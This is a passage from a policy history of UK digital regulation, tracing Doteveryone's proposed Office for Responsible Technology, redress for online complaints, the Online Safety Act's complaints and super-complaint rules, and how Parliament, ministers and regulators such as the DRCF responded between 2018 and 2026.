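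Users who say "nothing happened" cannot tell whether the company ignored their report or looked into it, disagreed and told nobody. The survey is therefore strong evidence that companies should have to reply, but weaker evidence that people need an outside body to overrule them. People's wish for more places to seek help is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which 92% wanted one place to find out their rights.

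In May 2020, Massey and colleagues similarly argued that good redress is more a matter of process than outcome, because many online services are free and a refund or compensation often makes no sense. People told the group that they complained to vent their frustration, regain trust in a service or spare others the same trouble. The group therefore drew up seven principles for the regulator to enforce. For example, a company should put the complaint link where problems occur, tell the user at every step what will happen next, and make its complaints pages as easy to use as its sales pages. It should also publish data about complaints and record the design changes it has made in response.

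This suits a person who reports abuse and hears nothing back. It helps the mortgage borrower, who wants her money, or a trader whose account a platform has wrongly closed, much less, because they could get a prompt and polite reply and still be refused.

Massey and colleagues proposed super-complainants for disputes that companies left unresolved, because they expected a traditional ombudsman to be overwhelmed by cases. Designated charities would collect these disputes and report any patterns to the regulator, along with the occasional single case that raised a new question, such as a conflict between two users' rights. Nobody would decide an ordinary complaint that fitted neither description. Doteveryone had promised backstop mediation for such complaints in 2018, so this was a considerable retreat, though perhaps a realistic one. The new plan also relied on organisations that might not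 be able to carry it out. Massey and colleagues counted nearly 100 groups helping people with online harms, but many were young, and they lacked the resources of a body like Citizens Advice.

Doteveryone also built a prototype called the Online Resolution Service with Resolver, a service that helps consumers make complaints. Users answered eight questions and learned what their rights were. The service would then send their complaint to the company, a regulator or the police, and email them a few weeks later to ask whether the matter was settled. Charities could write the guidance for their own subjects, and would receive statistics on the problems people reported. The team tested the prototype with members of the public and charities, but because of the pandemic it could speak to only one small company.

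The prototype gave people a single place to send complaints, which the plan for sector ombudsmen had lacked, and it did not need an Act of Parliament. But it could not make companies reply, and Massey and colleagues asked the government to pay for a team to develop it. In Doteveryone's 2020 survey report, Miller and colleagues again recommended an Office for Responsible Technology.

### Complaints under the Online Safety Act

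Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act* in October 2023 and made Ofcom the regulator. As in Doteveryone's design, complaints go to the company first. The Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* explains that every regulated service on which users share content has duties on content reporting and complaints procedures. *Provisions coming into force on 10th January 2024* lists section 21, which contains the complaints duties.

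Ofcom's oversight has some features of the audits that Doteveryone wanted. The Act requires Ofcom to publish a report on how clear and easy companies' complaints procedures are, and on whether companies respond appropriately and in good time. Doteveryone wanted such reporting twice a year. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it deals with users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. These reports cover only two kinds of content on one platform, which is much narrower than a general audit, and the platform is not rated.

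The UK government proposed super-complaints before Doteveryone backed them, and they later became part of the law. Under the rules in the government's *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements* (2025), a complaint must concern a systemic problem, normally across several services and only exceptionally on one. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible, or 15 if the organisation has qualified within the past five years, and then 90 days to consider the complaint. It can pause the countdown only while it waits for information from the complainant.

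According to Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints*, a complainant must represent users or the public, be independent of the services that Ofcom regulates, contribute regularly to public discussion as an expert, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance. There is no fixed list of approved organisations. Ministers originally wanted to require experience and a strong track record, but dropped this after consultation so that new groups could qualify. The change sensibly addressed Massey and colleagues' worry that many of the expert groups were young, but not their other worry, that the groups were short of money and staff. Some charities told the government that the cost and complexity of preparing a complaint could put them off.

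The scheme started on 31 December 2025, and Ofcom published its *Statement and Guidance* for complainants on 10 February 2026. On 16 July, Ofcom said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had not yet received any super-complaints. The lack of complaints is what one would expect if Doteveryone was right about the charities' capacity. But five months after the guidance is too early to call the scheme a failure, since a well-evidenced complaint takes time to prepare.

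Individuals cannot use the scheme. In a debate on the rules, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 15th July 2025* (2025), the minister told the House of Lords that super-complaints could not be about individual pieces of content either. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints expression of interest form* (2025) explains that a member of the public can report a concern through Ofcom's complaints portal. The report gives Ofcom information but does not settle the person's dispute.

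Section 217 of the Act allows for a version of backstop mediation. It would let ministers require the providers of Category 1 services, broadly the largest social media platforms, to take part in outside dispute resolution and pay the costs of the people who use it. The first regulations would have to require an impartial procedure and leave people free to go to court. Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt had proposed a similar arrangement for social media, with compulsory participation at the industry's expense.

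But section 217 only gives ministers a power, and they cannot use it yet. Ofcom must first report on complaints procedures and advise them whether to use the power, and they must publish a response within three months. Ofcom has two years to produce the report from the day section 160 comes into force, which had not happened by November 2023. The report does not seem to have appeared by late 2026. In July 2026 Ofcom was still consulting on other duties for Category 1 services, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026).

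Someone whose social media company rejects a complaint therefore still has no general outside scheme to take it to, other than the courts, although the ICO can look at matters of personal data. Broadband and pay-TV customers can take their complaints to dispute resolution services, as Ofcom's *Notification of proposed changes to the Complaints Report* points out, although Ofcom itself cannot investigate their individual complaints either.

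## How Parliament, government and regulators responded, 2018 to 2026

### The event in Parliament

Doteveryone presented its proposal in Parliament in November 2018, a month after publishing it. The record of the event, *Let's prove tech companies wrong on regulation*, is the think tank's own. Among the people it quotes are Lane Fox, Doteveryone's founder, who chaired the event, and Dido Harding, a Doteveryone trustee and former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk. The record is therefore unlikely to include hostile questions, but it does contain some doubts.

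Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow minister for industrial strategy, science and innovation, gave the warmest response, praising the recommendations and complaining that a think tank had done work the government should have done years earlier. Damian Collins, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, had recently used Parliament's Serjeant-at-Arms to get documents about Facebook's practices. He wanted regulators to anticipate problems and to ask whether a company behaved ethically, as well as whether it removed illegal content. But he was open to giving that work to Ofcom and the ICO, so he supported stronger regulation more than the Office itself.

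Azeem Azhar, an entrepreneur who publishes the newsletter Exponential View, doubted that regulators could foresee what founders could not. He pointed out that Uber's first business plan was for a limousine service in about seven American cities. But he agreed that people in the industry had discussed the dominance of large networks many years before it became a public worry. Regulators may therefore be better at predicting how a type of market will develop than what one company will do. Azhar wanted each rule to have a defined outcome, and he wanted regulators to be able to wind back any rule that failed.

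Stephen Gilbert, who chaired the Lords inquiry into internet regulation, wanted regulators to work together more closely but worried about their power. Stefan Hunt of the CMA had argued for rules based on broad principles and set in advance. Gilbert worried that if Parliament required only that a service be fair, the regulator would end up deciding what fairness means. He wanted Parliament to have a way to assert society's priorities. Harding thought that Britain needed both a specialist digital body and better digital skills in every regulator, and that little would change until the government made this a priority.

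### The Digital Authority

Gilbert's committee published its report in March 2019. The report describes the Office in one sentence, with a footnote to Doteveryone's October report, and two paragraphs later recommends a new body, the Digital Authority, to co-ordinate regulators.

The House of Lords committee later named the Communications and Digital Committee proposed ten functions for the Authority, several of which closely resemble the Office's. The Authority would look for gaps in regulation and recommend new powers, watch for emerging risks, keep a pool of expert investigators for regulators to consult, and inform both Parliament and the public. It would also survey public attitudes, uphold human rights and children's rights online, and deal with regulators abroad. None of the ten functions concerns redress, so the Authority would not have given people a new place to take unresolved complaints.

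The Authority would have had more power over regulators than the Office would. It could have instructed them to address a specific problem, and would have had to go to the government and Parliament for new powers only if the problem lay outside every regulator's remit. For example, it could have told the Electoral Commission and the ICO to investigate online political adverts with the powers they already had. A legal requirement to label the adverts would still have needed Parliament.

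The regulators' chief executives would have sat on the Authority's board, alongside independent members and an independent chair. The chief executives would have known where the gaps were, and would have found it harder to ignore decisions they had helped to make. But they would also have been judging their own organisations, which Doteveryone had wanted an outsider to do. The committee also wanted the Authority to be independent of government but to report to a Cabinet Office minister. Quarterly reports to Parliament, examined by a new joint committee of both Houses, would have partly offset the minister's influence.

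Doteveryone probably had some influence on the committee's recommendation, but the committee might well have recommended something similar without it. The citation shows that the committee knew of the Office when it made its recommendation, but it could have got the idea elsewhere. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had suggested a body to scan the horizon and help co-ordinate regulators, and an Ofcom director had told the peers that an overarching body had "real attractions". The pool of experts and the work with the public are closer to Doteveryone's plan than to Denham's suggestion as the committee summarised it. Coldicutt had also given evidence to the inquiry, and Gilbert had attended the November event.

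Doteveryone's description of the problem gained acceptance more easily than its proposed solution. Another parliamentary committee, the Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted Doteveryone's description of a "patchwork" of regulation in a report on children and social media. It is possible to accept that description and still prefer giving Ofcom more powers to creating a new office.

### The government chooses a duty of care

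Jeremy Wright, the Culture Secretary, spoke at Doteveryone's conference on 31 January 2019. The published text, *Jeremy Wright's speech at Doteveryone's Responsible Tech conference*, does not mention the Office. Wright said instead that the CDEI would work out how and where the government needed to regulate AI. He also said Doteveryone would receive money from a £1 million government fund for digital leadership in charities. Ministers evidently liked Doteveryone, but they did not take up its main proposal.

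In April 2019 the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed a statutory duty of care for services on which people share content or communicate with one another, and an independent regulator to enforce it. This was closer to the internet regulator Doteveryone had called for in May 2018 than to the Office for Responsible Technology it later proposed instead. Doteveryone said it was pleased that its research had contributed to the policy, though its own green paper had credited the duty of care to William Perrin.

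The government replied to the Lords on 15 May 2019, according to UK Parliament. It described the committee's recommendations as "closely aligned" with its own approach, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee’s report*. It was much less definite about the Digital Authority. Genista McIntosh, a Labour member of the committee, read out its comments on the Authority in a debate on 12 June (Hansard, 2019). Ministers accepted that regulators needed a co-ordinated approach, thought that merging some of their functions "could" help, and promised to consider the matter carefully. McIntosh called this "a bit lukewarm".

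Harding, who had recently left Doteveryone's board and declared the connection, gave the best speech for the Authority. In her experience, a large company learning to use digital technology progressed faster if it brought its specialists together for a time. She also warned that technology companies ran a single lobbying operation on safety and competition, while government dealt with the two separately. The culture department also had a conflict of interest, because it was trying to attract investment from the companies it was supposed to restrain. An Authority under the Cabinet Office would have reduced that conflict, though ministers there want investment too.

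The minister, Henry Ashton, gave the government's answer in Hansard's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019). He said that the CDEI would do part of the Authority's forward-looking work and that the government still intended to put the CDEI on a statutory basis. His main worry was that setting up a new regulator while co-ordinating the existing ones would take time, when some harms needed attention at once. When Ashton repeated that the government was considering the Authority, Wilf Stevenson, a Labour peer, remarked that this did not seem to advance the argument very much.

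Speed was a reasonable concern, but the government's own route was slow, since Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023. A small co-ordinating body could have started work in the meantime, at least informally. An Authority with power to instruct regulators would have needed its own legislation, which might have taken just as long.

In its July 2019 response to the White Paper, Doteveryone welcomed the duty of care but argued that Britain now needed the Office more than before. The new regulator would be one of many initiatives, including a code on services used by children, a review of digital competition and a forthcoming white paper on consumer markets. Doteveryone thought these overlapped and could conflict, and wanted the Office to oversee them and make them coherent.

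Its best example was online fraud. The White Paper excluded economic harms from the duty of care, although 43% of people aged 65 and over believed that scammers had targeted them. Scams can reach people through the same posts and messages as other harmful material, so it would be artificial for a platform to look for one and ignore the other. Parliament later included fraudulent advertising in the Online Safety Act without the help of an Office, which suggests that ordinary consultation can find some gaps in regulation, though slowly.

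Doteveryone also objected to the White Paper's plan for codes of practice on particular harms. It argued that the list of harms would keep growing and that companies would concentrate on removing material after the event. It proposed codes on what companies do, such as how they design a service or handle complaints. It wanted the heaviest duties to fall on "systemically important" services, a term borrowed from banking, where regulators watch some institutions more closely because their failure would damage everyone else. To identify these services, the regulator would consider how many people used them and whether those people had alternatives. Doteveryone also opposed any requirement for companies to read encrypted messages. The Office would not have settled these questions, because they were about the design of one regulator.

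### A voluntary forum

Doteveryone renewed its call for the Office in 2020 and closed the same year. The call got some attention in the specialist press, including SCL's news item for technology lawyers, *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020).

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the FCA joined as a full member in April 2021, according to the House of Lords Library. Membership is voluntary and the forum cannot give orders. Stephen Almond of the ICO told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the forum's members could not overrule one another and that each remained accountable for its own decisions.

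The forum's main achievement was to get regulators to talk to each other earlier. Kate Davies of Ofcom said that they now discussed each other's plans while drafting them, whereas previously they had tried to make finished rules fit together. The CMA and the ICO, for instance, issued a joint statement on competition and data protection. These aims can conflict when a competition regulator wants a dominant company to share data with its rivals but the people described in the data do not want it shared.

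The DRCF told the peers that it could provide some of the Digital Authority's benefits without a new body. It said a new body would create more relationships to manage and might duplicate scarce staff. The DRCF's members had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about staff was sound. The committee accepted that a skills shortage might make the Authority difficult to set up in the short term.

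The forum reproduced part of the hub of specialists proposed for the Office. Its members planned to pool their horizon scanning and were exploring joint recruitment. Will Hayter of the CMA explained that otherwise each regulator could easily put ten people to work on any one new technology, which would be an irresponsible use of its resources.

The forum's small membership was a weakness. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, noted that it was working on children's rights although the Children's Commissioner was not a member. Davies replied that expanding too quickly would slow the work, and that a specialist such as the ASA might want to join only the discussions on advertising. The forum held round tables with other regulators, which seems a fair compromise for a co-ordinating body, but a small regulator outside it still had no right to call on its experts.

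Coldicutt, by then a non-executive at Ofcom but speaking for herself, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the DRCF was "a very useful administrative body" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). She said Britain needed something more, partly because the public still had no "front door for redress". David Lipsey, a Labour peer, gave the example of an unsolicited email he had just received selling a financial product. He could not decide whether to complain to the FCA or the ICO. Coldicutt thought a public service could grow out of the DRCF if more regulators joined and it hired people with different skills. She did not ask for the Office by name, and said nobody loved the idea of ever more regulatory bodies.

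### The rejected Digital Regulation Board

In December 2021 the Lords committee recommended turning the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board. The Board could settle conflicts between regulators by directing its members, who would have legal duties to consult and co-operate. An independent chair would answer to Parliament for how the Board used this power. The committee wanted more regulators to join, and again proposed a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation. As before, it did not recommend a complaints service.

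Regulators' aims can conflict over encryption, for example. Encryption protects users' privacy, so a data protection regulator may favour it, but it can also hide the abuse of children, so a safety regulator may want less of it. Elena Abrusci, one of the committee's witnesses, warned that the more powerful regulators might dominate the forum unless it had an independent chair or a procedure for such trade-offs.

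The government refused in March 2022. According to the House of Lords Library, it argued that a body with power to direct regulators would confuse their independence and accountability. It said the government and the legislature should handle trade-offs between regulators and conflicts between their remits. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, nevertheless welcomed the government's agreement that regulators should work together more closely, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Committee’s report on digital regulation* (2022).

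The constitutional argument against the Board has some force. If Ofcom wanted a messaging service to detect images of abuse and the ICO feared for everyone's privacy, the Board would have had to choose between them, and voters could not have removed it. But rejecting the Board did not give such decisions to Parliament. Unless ministers legislated, Ofcom and the ICO still had to settle them between themselves, in a forum accountable to Parliament only through its individual members.

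The argument against delegating decisions about trade-offs has very little force against the Office, because Doteveryone meant it to advise and not to direct. Ministers and Parliament would still have made every such decision, with better information. The exception is redress, since binding decisions on disputes about speech are the sort of choice ministers did not want to delegate.

When the House of Lords debated its Communications and Digital Committee's report in July 2022, the minister Stephen Parkinson added two practical objections. He said a statutory body would complicate the system while regulators' remits were still changing, and would be slower than an informal one. Both objections do apply to the Office. Parkinson said the government preferred legal changes that would let Ofcom share information from its online safety work with other regulators and require the CMA's new Digital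 Markets Unit to consult several of them. The ICO would also have to consult when it considered growth, innovation and competition.

Such duties are useful when two regulators are dealing with the same company, but not when a practice falls outside every regulator's remit, because there is nobody to consult. The Office's review of remits was meant to find those practices.

The committee's experience, however, shows the limits of an advisory Office. Between 2018 and 2022 the peers took evidence, identified gaps and recommended changes, which was much of what Doteveryone wanted the Office to do. Ministers agreed with a good deal of the analysis but put off the main recommendation in 2019 and rejected its successor in 2022. The Office would have had permanent staff and the power to obtain companies' data, so its recommendations might have rested on better evidence, but ministers could have refused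 them just as easily.

### Regulators and AI

The spread of AI revived the idea of a shared pool of experts. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's advisory AI Council, told the Lords committee in 2021 that regulators lacked the skills to deal with all the problems AI would bring. She described a possible hub where regulators could work with academics and industry. By July 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had also recommended that regulators pool resources, as Parkinson told the peers.

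Ministers continued to rely mainly on the separate regulators. In February 2024 they announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI capabilities, just over a quarter of what Doteveryone estimated the Office would cost each year. Split equally among Britain's roughly 90 regulators, the £10 million would give each about £110,000, enough for perhaps one specialist for a year. The money would be worth much more if regulators shared the specialists it paid for.

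In the same month the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name included "responsible technology", the phrase Doteveryone favoured, but the unit was still part of a government department, and the law ministers had promised in 2018 to secure its independence had never been passed. Its job was to help organisations adopt AI and data-driven technology responsibly, which was far from the independent role Doteveryone had wanted for it.

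In April 2024 the DRCF opened a pilot AI and Digital Hub, where companies with new products could get joint answers to questions that concerned more than one of the four regulators. Sfeir-Tait had told the peers in 2021 that start-ups needed somewhere to ask which rules applied to them. The hub was for businesses, so Lipsey would still have had to choose between the FCA and the ICO.

In October 2024 the new Labour government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office, which took over the Regulatory Horizons Council. Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had welcomed Doteveryone's proposals in November 2018, complained in the 2022 debate that the Council was "shadowy" and rarely published anything. The new office works across regulators, as the Office for Responsible Technology would have done, but ministers created it to cut delays and bring new technologies to market faster.
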